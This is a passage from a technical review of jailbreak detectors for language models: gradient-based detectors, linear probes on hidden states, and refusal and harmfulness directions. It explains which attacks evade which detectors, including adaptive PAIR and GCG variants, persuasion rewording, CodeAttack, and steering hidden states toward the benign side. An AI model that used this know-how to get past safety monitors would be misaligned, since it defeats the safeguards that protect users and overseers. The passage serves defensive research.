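Ten replies are a small sample, so a chance change in one reply can strongly affect the estimated slope. Suppose the model answers a prompt ten times out of ten, then refuses once in ten after a perturbation. The estimate f falls from 1 to 0.9, and dividing this change of 0.1 by μ = 0.02 gives a slope of size 5.

This slope multiplies the random vector u, which has a length of about 64 when the embedding has 4,096 entries, so a slope of 5 can't be compared directly with the threshold. The highest norm that Hu and colleagues report, 1,013, allows a rough conversion. The formula gives almost exactly this value if every reply switches from an answer to a refusal in all ten directions and the sum is divided by ten, so the published norms are apparently averages. On that scale, one changed reply contributes a vector of length 32. The thresholds were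 429 for Llama-2-7B and 131 for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model based on Llama-2.

If Vicuna refuses a prompt 20% of the time, both as written and after any small perturbation, the refusal loss around that prompt is flat and the true gradient is zero. Random differences between samples of ten would still typically give an estimated norm of about 160, enough to flag the prompt. A prompt that Vicuna never refuses, with or without perturbation, would give a norm of exactly zero. So on Vicuna the second check may partly work as a stricter version of the first, catching prompts that the model refuses only occasionally. On Llama-2, where the threshold is higher, a prompt would rarely be flagged by chance alone.

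Hu and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks as N and P grow. However, their bound includes the error in f multiplied by √d/μ, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. With their settings this factor is 3,200, so an error of 0.1 in f adds 320 to the bound. They also tested two ways of increasing the number of queries from 10 to 40. Adding directions raised the average true positive rate by 0.137, while adding replies per estimate raised it by only 0.026. Reducing the noise in f therefore helped little in that test, although it might have helped more if the runs with added replies had used more than one direction.

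### Gradient Cuff's results in 2024

The original test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, six kinds of jailbreak built from them, and 100 benign prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

| Version | Llama-2-7B: attacks stopped | Llama-2-7B: benign refused | Vicuna-7B: attacks stopped | Vicuna-7B: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
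| Both checks, 1% budget | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both checks, 5% budget | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as stopped if either check flags it or the model then refuses it. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks with no detector at all, so the first check added very little, and the gradient check accounted for most of the stopped attacks. A perplexity filter with a similar false positive rate stopped 73.2% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 40.1% on Vicuna.

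On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff stopped all the Base64 prompts and 89% of the GCG prompts, but only 49% of those from AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to write readable jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works every time, even after a small perturbation, has a high, flat refusal loss, so neither check can catch it.

Hu and colleagues tried to produce such prompts by changing GCG to search for suffixes that also succeed when noise is added to the prompt. The median norm on Vicuna fell from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold of 131, and detection hardly changed. An adaptive version of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies, cut the share of attacks stopped on Vicuna from 69% to 36%, even though it needed neither gradients nor knowledge of how the detector worked.

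### Both detectors in a comparison from 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared both detectors with their own method on ten attacks and four open models, using benign prompts that included pseudo-malicious ones. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten attacks, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Model | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.813 (0.252 to 0.979) | 0.647 (0.512 to 0.772) |
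| Llama3-8B | 0.632 (0.065 to 0.967) | 0.432 (0.187 to 0.688) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.473 (0.043 to 0.876) | 0.600 (0.340 to 0.820) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.380 (0.012 to 0.683) | 0.668 (0.430 to 0.907) |

Several of these values are well below 0.5. GradSafe's lowest is 0.012, for Vicuna and SAA, an attack that combines hand-written templates with a random search for a suffix. The benign prompt scored higher in almost 99% of the pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, so the scores separated the two groups nearly perfectly but in the wrong order.

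Reversing the rule for Vicuna would raise the AUROC of 0.012 to 0.988, but it would also lower the AUROC for TAP, another automated attack, from 0.683 to 0.317. On Llama2-7B, the original rule already worked for SAA, with an AUROC of 0.886. A developer would have to know the attack in advance to choose the direction. Because the right direction varies by attack, a mean AUROC near 0.5 does not necessarily mean the scores are random. GradSafe's mean of 0.473 on Mistral includes 0.876 for GCG and 0.043 for SAA.

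It isn't clear why the order reverses. Perhaps a strong jailbreak makes the model so likely to begin with "Sure" that the gradient no longer resembles one that would undo safety training. A pseudo-malicious prompt that makes "Sure" less likely could then score higher than the attack. GradSafe also did best on Llama2-7B, the model it was designed on, and worst on Vicuna, where jailbreaks succeed far more often. This fits the earlier finding that the method fails without safety training, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

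The comparison warrants caution because Zhang and colleagues developed a competing detector and ran both methods with the recommended settings instead of tuning them for each model. AUROC does not depend on the final threshold, but it does depend on choices such as which gradient slices to keep.

The scores for Gradient Cuff are also hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, where it caught 90% of GCG prompts on Llama2-7B at a false positive rate of 5%. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on those prompts, but in the ten-attack comparison its AUROC for GCG on the same model was 0.570. The two experiments used different benign prompts, but if the attack scores were similar, at least 37% of the benign prompts in the ten-attack comparison would have to score above the threshold used in the other experiment. Even among the pseudo-malicious prompts in that other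 experiment, only 12% did.

The first check might explain some of this. A prompt that the model always refuses, even after perturbation, has a flat refusal loss and a gradient norm of zero. The full method catches it at the first check, but a score based on the norm alone would rank it among the most benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe the decision as a threshold on the norm and don't mention the first check. If they left it out, the AUROC understates the full method's performance, especially on models that refuse many of the attacks.

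Neither detector was reliable across models in this comparison, though the evidence against GradSafe is clearer. Zhang and colleagues also found that an adaptive attack cut GradSafe's true positive rate to 12% on Llama2-7B and to zero on Vicuna. They list a newer gradient detector, SafeQuant (2025), which needs jailbreak examples and more resources to train, but they did not test it.

### Gradient traces in images

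For images, an attack that follows gradients can leave a detectable trace. In *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) studied attacks based on projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual step-by-step search for an adversarial image. They conjectured that such an attack moves an image to a place where the network is unusually close to linear. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the gradients around an attacked image should point in nearly the same direction.

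The detector runs its own attack on the image it has to judge and saves the gradient after each step. It then computes the cosine between every pair of saved gradients. If the image is clean, the attack starts from scratch and the early gradients differ a good deal. If someone has already attacked the image, the new attack continues the old one and the cosines are high from the start. The detector summarises the cosines in two numbers and passes them to a small classifier, which needs only a few dozen training images.

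Like Gradient Cuff, this detector examines a model's behaviour around a single input and doesn't compare the input with stored examples. The trace appears only if the original attack takes many gradient steps and the two attacks use the same kind of limit on the perturbation, the same loss and related target labels. An attacker who wanted to hide the trace by optimising against the detector would need second derivatives, and Zhou and Patel calculate that one matrix of these for a standard ImageNet photograph takes 84.4 GiB of memory. But the attacker can avoid this by using a different kind of attack that the detector isn't sensitive to, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

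## Linear separation in the hidden states of language models

A probe on hidden states adds almost no computation, unlike GradSafe and Gradient Cuff. The guarded model already computes the hidden states when it processes a prompt, so the detector only has to take an inner product with one of them. Like GradSafe, the probe requires access to the model's internals.

### How to build a probe

A model with 32 layers produces 1,600 hidden states for a 50-token prompt, one per token per layer. Most developers use the hidden states at the last token, because each hidden state in these models depends only on its own token and the ones before it. However, a chat model wraps the user's text in a template that adds a few fixed tokens at the end. The hidden states at the last token of the user's text and the last token of the template can both depend on the whole request, but experiments described below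 suggest that they carry different information.

A typical recipe has four steps:

1. Run the frozen model on labelled prompts and save the hidden state of the chosen token at every layer.
2. Rescale each entry of these vectors to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training prompts.
3. Fit logistic regression at each layer, with a penalty on large weights, and keep the layer with the best cross-validated accuracy.
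4. Set the threshold on benign prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, used nearly the same method to detect dangerous instructions to household robots, but kept the default probability threshold of 0.5. Choosing the best of several dozen layers is a form of fitting, so the chosen layer's cross-validated accuracy is slightly too high and the final test needs new prompts.

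The cruder difference-of-means method replaces the logistic regression in step 3. If μ_H and μ_B are the mean hidden states of the harmful and benign training prompts, it sets

w = μ_H − μ_B and b = −w · (μ_H + μ_B)/2

This rule flags a hidden state h if it is closer to μ_H than to μ_B. Expanding the squared distances shows why:

‖h − μ_B‖² − ‖h − μ_H‖² = 2(w · h + b)

Comparing an input with two class averages may look like a neighbourhood method, but it is a linear rule.

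Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression takes into account how widely the points spread in each direction, but its weights can depend heavily on the sample. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split 300 unsafe instructions at random into two groups and trained a probe to separate each group from the same safe instructions. The two probes' weight vectors were about 60° apart on average.

### An example in two dimensions

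Suppose hidden states have only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and a developer has four labelled prompts. The benign ones are at (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2), and the harmful ones are at (5, 2) and (5, 4), with mean (5, 3). The difference of means is w = (4, 1), and the midpoint between the means gives b = −14.5.

| Prompt | Position | Score 4x₁ + x₂ − 14.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (1, 1) | −9.5 | Pass |
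| Benign | (1, 3) | −7.5 | Pass |
| Harmful | (5, 2) | 7.5 | Flag |
| Harmful | (5, 4) | 9.5 | Flag |
| New jailbreak | (2.5, 3.5) | −1.0 | Pass |

The probe separates the training prompts by a wide margin but misses the jailbreak, which falls between the two groups. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −2 would catch the jailbreak. But a pseudo-malicious prompt at (3.25, 1) would score −0.5, higher than the jailbreak, so any threshold low enough to flag the jailbreak would also flag this prompt.

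A different line, given by the rule x₁ + x₂ > 5, sorts all six prompts correctly. Many other lines separate the four original prompts just as well, so the developer needs labelled examples from the space between the groups to find this one.

### Benign and plain harmful prompts

Three studies from 2024 showed that chat models represent openly harmful requests differently from benign ones. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, took the most care to control for other differences between the two sets of questions. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of questions around the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They kept 100 questions of each kind, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

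Zheng and colleagues ran these questions through eight 7-billion-parameter chat models and took the last token's hidden state at the top layer. They reduced each state to two numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most without using the labels. A straight line divided most of the harmful questions from most of the harmless ones. By Cover's formula, a straight line can produce only 39,802 of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings of 200 points in two dimensions. A nearly clean split is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

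Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, reused the same 200 questions, so their study adds new models but no independent prompts. The two groups separated clearly in three Llama models and hardly at all in plots for Gemma-7B. The difference between the groups accounted for at least 43% of the total variance on Llama-2-7B, compared with 8% on Gemma-7B. Lin and colleagues conclude that Gemma-7B can't distinguish the groups, but these results don't establish that, because two groups can differ reliably in a direction that contributes little to the total variance. A probe might find that direction even when a plot doesn't show it.

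In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers, including a linear one, on the hidden states at every layer to separate harmful prompts from normal ones. They drew 500 prompts from a harmful pool, taken from AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and a normal pool written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy on the held-out 30% was close to 80% after the first layer and above 95% a few layers later, both in chat models and in base models, which have had no safety training.

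Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. The classifiers might instead have separated the prompts by author, since different people wrote the harmful and normal ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that overfitting is not the explanation, because their classifiers performed at chance on the embedding layer, before any processing. But with the chat template in place, the last token is the same for every prompt, so its embedding can't carry information about the prompt. Chance accuracy there is guaranteed and doesn't rule out a shortcut in later layers.

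Probes could also be relying on word choice. On a public set of robot instructions, Wang and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts reached an accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 86% to 88% for their probes. They then built 10,000 instructions in which the danger depends on the combination of an object and a place, so no single word is enough to identify it. The word-count classifier scored an AUROC of 0.497, about chance, while a probe on layer 25 of a small Qwen model reached 0.718. The probe therefore used some information beyond vocabulary, though far less than its scores on ordinary test sets would suggest. The experiment provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because these instructions are dangerous for physical reasons and aren't disguised requests.

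Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, a visual tool for studying jailbreaks, report that the accuracy of linear probes rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. They trained the probes on 3,600 prompts and validated them on 400, all from the attack-enhanced part of the SALAD-Bench dataset. The probes probably learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones, since the tool's plots contrast the two. Given the source of the prompts, the task was not to tell benign prompts from plain harmful ones. Separating successful attacks from failed ones is harder than Zhou and colleagues' task, which may be why accuracy rose more slowly with depth.

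### Where jailbreaks lie

Lin and colleagues also used the last layer to locate jailbreaks on the line from the average harmful question to the average harmless one. Their distances can be converted into percentages of the length of this line, with 0% at the harmful average and 100% at the harmless one. Each figure describes the centre of a group, and "failed" means that the model refused or gave an unrelated answer.

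| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AdvBench requests | 6% | 28% | 10% |
| GCG, failed | 20% | 45% | 49% |
| GCG, successful | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| AutoDAN, failed | 17% | 41% | 23% |
| AutoDAN, successful | 49% | 53% | 45% |
| PAIR, failed | 59% | 61% | 57% |
| PAIR, successful | 68% | 64% | 55% |

Successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts were centred near the midpoint between the two class means, where a difference-of-means probe puts its boundary. Within each attack, successful prompts had generally moved further than failed ones. This pattern doesn't hold across attacks, because failed PAIR prompts had moved further than successful GCG prompts on all three models.

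Lin and colleagues tested whether the movement helps an attack by changing GCG's objective to push the hidden state towards the harmless average. On Llama-2-13B, the attack's success rate rose from 26% to 62%. This supports their account and also means an attacker who can read the weights can aim directly for the benign side of the boundary.

The position of jailbreaks also depends on the layer. In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) plotted 60 benign prompts, 60 plain harmful ones and 60 jailbreaks made with GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and TAP. At layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks lay near the harmful prompts. By layer 12 they had moved slightly towards the benign ones, and at the last layer they lay between the two groups, much as Lin and colleagues found.

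Zhao, Dou and Huang checked the pattern on 5,082 prompts from ToxicChat. They trained classifiers on the benign prompts and the harmful prompts that the model refused, then tested them on the harmful prompts it did not refuse. Accuracy was above 80% up to the twelfth layer on both Llama-2 and Vicuna, and lower in later layers. If the test contained only harmful prompts, as the description suggests, this accuracy is a true positive rate and doesn't measure false alarms. The Llama-2 test had only 82 harmful prompts, and a harmful prompt that a model answers isn't necessarily a jailbreak.

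EEG-Defender (EEG stands for "early exit generation") compares a prompt's hidden state at each early and middle layer with the average states for benign and refused prompts. It counts the layers where the prompt's state is closer in angle to the refused average, and stops the model before it replies if the count reaches a threshold. The comparison at each layer is a linear rule, but the count across layers is not linear.

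Jailbreaks lie near the harmful prompts but can still be distinguished from them. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort prompts into jailbreak, plain harmful and normal. On Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was 85% after the first layer and 99% at the sixth. The jailbreaks came from GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception, which wraps requests in nested stories. These methods leave obvious marks, such as gibberish or a recurring story frame, and the classifier may have been detecting those marks.

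Two newer studies use jailbreaks that people shared online. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, took prompts from a public Hugging Face dataset, 240 for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2, a model without the usual attention mechanism. They compressed each layer's hidden states by tensor decomposition, which is related to PCA but also accounts for token position, and trained simple classifiers on the result. The best layer differed between the two models. A linear classifier's F1 on GPT-J's layer outputs rose from 53% at layer 4 to 93% at layer 27. On the Mamba-2 component that replaces attention, it peaked at about 93% in the middle layers and fell below 80% by the last layer.

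A follow-up, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), used the same dataset on eight models, including base models and one whose refusals had been removed. It reports high F1 scores for all eight, with jailbreaks separable from benign prompts at early layers. However, the data consist mainly of role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, and exclude attacks built by optimisation, such as GCG and PAIR. The separation also appeared in GPT-J, a base model with no safety training, so a classifier might be detecting the style of a role-play prompt rather than its harmful aim.

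### One direction or several

The best-known evidence that a single direction matters comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). At a template token after the request, they subtracted the mean hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful ones and scaled the result to length one. If r is this vector, then

h′ = h − (r · h) r

is the hidden state h with its component along r removed. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, summarise the outcome: models no longer refused harmful requests after this removal, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For this reason r is known as the refusal direction.

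Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that r reflects the decision to refuse and that harmfulness has a separate direction. Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart in ordinary data, so the researchers looked at the exceptions. At the last token of the user's text, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to answered harmless requests than to refused harmful ones. At the last token of the template, both patterns reversed. Leaving out the template tokens cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of AdvBench requests from 96% to 59%.

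Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Llama-3-8B refuse nearly all harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions differ. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore appended a question for the model to answer with "Certainly" or "No", asking whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, at least in the three models tested.

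They also built a detector called Latent Guard. It separately averages the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at the last token of the user's text. It flags a new prompt if, on average over all layers, its hidden state is closer in angle to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks it flagged and the share of wrongly refused harmless prompts it passed.

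| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 91.6% |

Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18% of the persuasion prompts, and Latent Guard was weakest on persuasion for two of the three models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes shifted a prompt to the harmless side. Suffixes and templates more often suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal in place.

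Chua and colleagues found a similar split in 2026. They computed both directions on Llama-3.1-8B from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary conversations, then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27:

| Prompts | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High |
| DAN, a role-play without rules | High | Low |
| PAIR, rewriting by another model | Low | High |
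| CodeAttack, a request hidden in code | Low | Low |
| Benign | Low | Low |

A detector that uses only the refusal direction would miss DAN, one that uses only the harmfulness direction would miss PAIR, and both would miss CodeAttack. The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to write its answer, though more weakly for CodeAttack, so a detector could still catch some attacks from the first words of the reply. The model answered the PAIR prompts even though their refusal component was high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one refusal direction controls the outcome.

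This table also shows why "linearly separable" depends on the labels. If we code high as 1 and low as 0 and leave out CodeAttack, the rule "harmfulness + refusal > ½" separates benign prompts at (0, 0) from plain harmful ones at (1, 1), DAN at (1, 0) and PAIR at (0, 1). But a detector for jailbreaks alone would need a line with DAN and PAIR on one side and benign and plain harmful prompts on the other. No such line exists, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½), which would have to lie on both sides.

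In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues make the most direct case for non-linear structure. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, and no benign prompts, by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes on the last token's hidden state to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Probes that averaged the hidden states over all layers were about 70% to over 80% accurate on five models, but they often failed on attack methods left out of training.

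Kirch and colleagues then used the probes to change the models' behaviour. For a linear probe, they added a multiple of w to the hidden states. For a non-linear probe, which was a small neural network, they adjusted the hidden states by repeated gradient steps until the probe's output approached a target. The non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects, and attacks guided by these probes nearly doubled how often models complied with harmful requests. They conclude that the features behind jailbreak success are encoded non-linearly.

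However, the linear method makes a single shift of fixed size, while the non-linear method can keep moving each hidden state until it reaches the target. Some of the non-linear method's advantage may come from this procedure rather than from the shape of the boundary. A fairer test would limit both methods to shifts of the same length.

In Kadali and Papalexakis's 2025 tests on GPT-J's attention outputs, a non-linear classifier (a random forest) also outperformed a linear one, with an F1 of 94.5% against 77.1% at layer 26. But the linear classifier had exactly the same F1 at all six layers they tested, which looks more like a problem with the fit than a property of the model. A penalised linear classifier can fail if its input features have very small values, whereas a random forest isn't affected by their scale.

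The evidence for linear separation is strongest for plain harmful prompts against benign ones. The results on separate refusal and harmfulness directions are evidence against a single direction but are compatible with linear separation, since a probe can combine several directions in one vector w. A linear boundary can work well on familiar jailbreaks, but there is little reason to expect the same boundary to work on all jailbreaks.

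### Readable information and information the model uses

A highly accurate probe shows that a label can be read from the hidden states, but not that this information affects the model's reply. Zheng and colleagues found that, without a safety prompt, one Mistral model complied with 65% of their harmful questions, even though its hidden states largely distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones. Safety prompts reduced compliance and moved both groups in a direction associated with refusal, but didn't make the groups easier to separate.

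To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing r or adding the harmfulness direction, and check whether the output changes as predicted. *JailbreakLens* (2024) offers weaker evidence. It found that shifts in the hidden states correlate with shifts in the activity of key internal components across five models and seven jailbreak methods, but the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

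Even an intervention can be hard to interpret. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) skipped the layers where a classifier detected strong signs of a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 benign prompts. But they counted a jailbreak as stopped if the reply was garbled or truncated, so the result doesn't show that the skipped layers contained a specific jailbreak mechanism. They also warn that high separability at a layer doesn't mean the layer causes the behaviour.

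A detector can use information that the model doesn't act on, and may even do better with it. If a jailbreak works by suppressing the refusal signal, a detector based on that signal will tend to miss the attacks that succeed. The harmfulness signal can survive such an attack, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that it also survived fine-tuning on up to 400 examples that taught models to comply with harmful requests. Chua and colleagues tried to make the model use this signal by training it so that harmful prompts activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. On average, this cut the success rate of four attacks by more than three quarters on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

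### HiddenDetect, HSF and the safety polytope

HiddenDetect (2025) is a training-free detector for models that accept both images and text. It multiplies the last token's hidden state at each layer by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. It then takes the cosine between these scores and a vector that marks words typical of refusals, such as "sorry". It uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers where this cosine differs most between the two, and combines the values from those layers into one score. Because the detector relies on signs of refusal, an attack like DAN could evade it unless the refusal signal appears in the middle layers and fades later.

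HSF (hidden state filtering, 2024) joins the last-layer hidden states of the prompt's last few tokens into one long vector and passes it to a small neural network trained on labelled prompts. The network's decision boundary can be curved. In Zhao, Dou and Huang's plots, jailbreaks were furthest from the plain harmful prompts at the last layer, so HSF probably depends heavily on which attacks are in its training data.

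SaP (2025), the safety polytope, replaces the single hyperplane with several. A small learned encoder first transforms the hidden state h into a vector z. The detector treats z as safe only if

wₖ · z ≤ cₖ for every k

where training on labelled examples sets the weights wₖ and limits cₖ. The safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a cut gemstone, and an input counts as unsafe if it lies beyond any one of them. Different sides can therefore catch different kinds of harm. SaP can also move an unsafe hidden state back inside the polytope while the model is writing its reply. With only one side, it would be an ordinary linear probe on z.

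## When linear probes meet new data and harmless prompts with alarming words

Probes usually do well on held-out prompts from the collections that supplied their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) (not the Wang and colleagues who studied instructions to household robots) tested probes on other collections, and the probes did very poorly. They concluded that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Their experiments show convincingly that narrowly trained probes fail on new data, but are much weaker evidence about what a probe could learn from better data.

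### From one malicious dataset to another

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one benign and one malicious dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. They took the last token's hidden state at the last layer and fitted a support vector machine, which sets the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. On the held-out 20% of prompts, accuracy was at least 98% for every combination of model and datasets.

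The probes were trained on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious set. They were then tested on new data from HarmBench and AdvBench, which are entirely harmful, and Dolly, another harmless collection. The table gives the range over seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

| Malicious training set | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
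|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5% to 30.5% | 12.1% to 43.4% | 12.4% to 20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0% to 7.5% | 0.4% to 15.2% | 4.8% to 11.0% |

In nine of the fourteen cases, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. Larger models didn't help. With BeaverTailsEval as the malicious training set, the probe flagged 29% of HarmBench prompts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13% on the 70-billion-parameter one. Probes on first and middle layers and probes on base models also failed.

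A low catch rate can mean that the threshold is too high for the new data, or that the probe ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, which can't distinguish between these two failures. Suppose that at one threshold a probe catches a share t of the harmful prompts and flags a share f of the harmless ones. If we pair every harmful prompt with every harmless one, a share t(1 − f) of the pairs is certainly in the right order, because the harmful prompt lies above the threshold and the harmless one below it. A share f(1 − t) is certainly in the wrong order. The remaining pairs could go either way, so

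t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

On the larger Gemma model, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught no HarmBench prompts and flagged 10.2% of Dolly prompts, so its AUROC on these two sets could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. The probe that caught the most HarmBench prompts (30.5%) flagged 16% of Dolly prompts, so its AUROC is between 0.26 and 0.89.

### A shortcut that fits the results

ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval are mostly questions, whereas most Alpaca prompts are instructions. A probe could therefore separate the training set by distinguishing questions from instructions. Such a probe would miss most HarmBench and AdvBench requests, which are instructions, and would flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their figures well.

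Suppose hidden states have only two entries, x₁ for format (0 for an instruction, 3 for a question) and x₂ for harm (0 or 1). The training set contains harmless instructions at (0, 0) and harmful questions at (3, 1). The difference of means is w = (3, 1), and placing the boundary at the midpoint gives b = −5.

| Prompt | In training set? | Position | Score 3x₁ + x₂ − 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
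| Harmless instruction | Yes | (0, 0) | −5 | Pass |
| Harmful question | Yes | (3, 1) | 5 | Flag |
| Harmful instruction | No | (0, 1) | −4 | Pass |
| Harmless question | No | (3, 0) | 4 | Flag |

This probe gets both new kinds of prompt wrong, flagging the harmless questions and missing every harmful instruction. It still scores every harmful instruction above the harmless instructions, so the AUROC for harmful instructions is 1 against harmless instructions and 0 against harmless questions.

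Adding the two missing kinds of prompt to the training set fixes the probe. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), so w = (0, 1) and format no longer affects the score. The hidden states already contained the information about harm, but format separated the classes in the original training set at least as well.

### Probes compared with word counts

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the words of a prompt. If M stands for malicious and B for benign, the score is

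log( P(M) / P(B) ) + the sum over words of n(word) · log( p(word | M) / p(word | B) )

where n(word) counts how often the word occurs in the prompt. A word ten times as common in malicious training prompts as in benign ones adds log 10, or about 2.3, each time it appears. This is another linear rule, with word counts as the representation. Wang and colleagues also tried it with pairs and triples of neighbouring words. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, close to that of the probes.

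They infer that the probes may be relying on the same surface patterns. But if word counts alone nearly solve a test, a classifier that recognises harm will also score close to 100%, so a high score doesn't show whether a probe recognises harm or only surface patterns. They did not run naive Bayes on the new datasets, where its results might have differed from the probes' results.

A comparison on XSTest is more informative because its harmless and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "how to kill a Python process" and "how to kill a person". Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, divided these prompts into eight groups, each containing harmless prompts and their unsafe counterparts, then trained probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four base models, while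 the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The hidden states therefore provided information that those text features did not, and a linear probe could use it on kinds of prompt absent from its training data.

### "How to make a bread"

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on a benign dataset and the original malicious prompts, then tested them on the cleaned versions.

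The cleaned prompts are harmless, so the correct decision is to pass them. The probe for the smaller Gemma model wrongly flagged 75.6% of cleaned AdvBench prompts, an accuracy of 24.4%. Across all the models and datasets in this test, probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts. These results from Wang and colleagues contradict one of their own captions, which describes the probes as keeping high accuracy on cleaned prompts.

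GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing what they asked for, and most of the false alarms disappeared.

| Model | Malicious dataset | Cleaned prompts flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
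| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0% |

This is good evidence that these probes depended heavily on phrasing. The sentences about bread and bombs have the same form but differ in harm, and the probes mostly gave them the same label. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the cleaned Gemma prompts, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the result.

But the training data contained no harmless prompts in the style of the malicious ones, so a probe could separate the two sets by style alone. A fairer test of what the hidden states contain would add some cleaned prompts to the benign training set and test on the rest. Wang and colleagues show a PCA plot in which malicious and cleaned prompts lie close together, but a probe might still find a difference that the plot doesn't show.

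The paraphrasing test also lacks a control, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased the harmless versions but not the harmful originals. If the probes had still flagged paraphrased harmful prompts, that would have shown some sensitivity to harm. If they had classified those prompts as benign, the drop in false alarms would only mean that the probes classify text rewritten by GPT-4o as benign.

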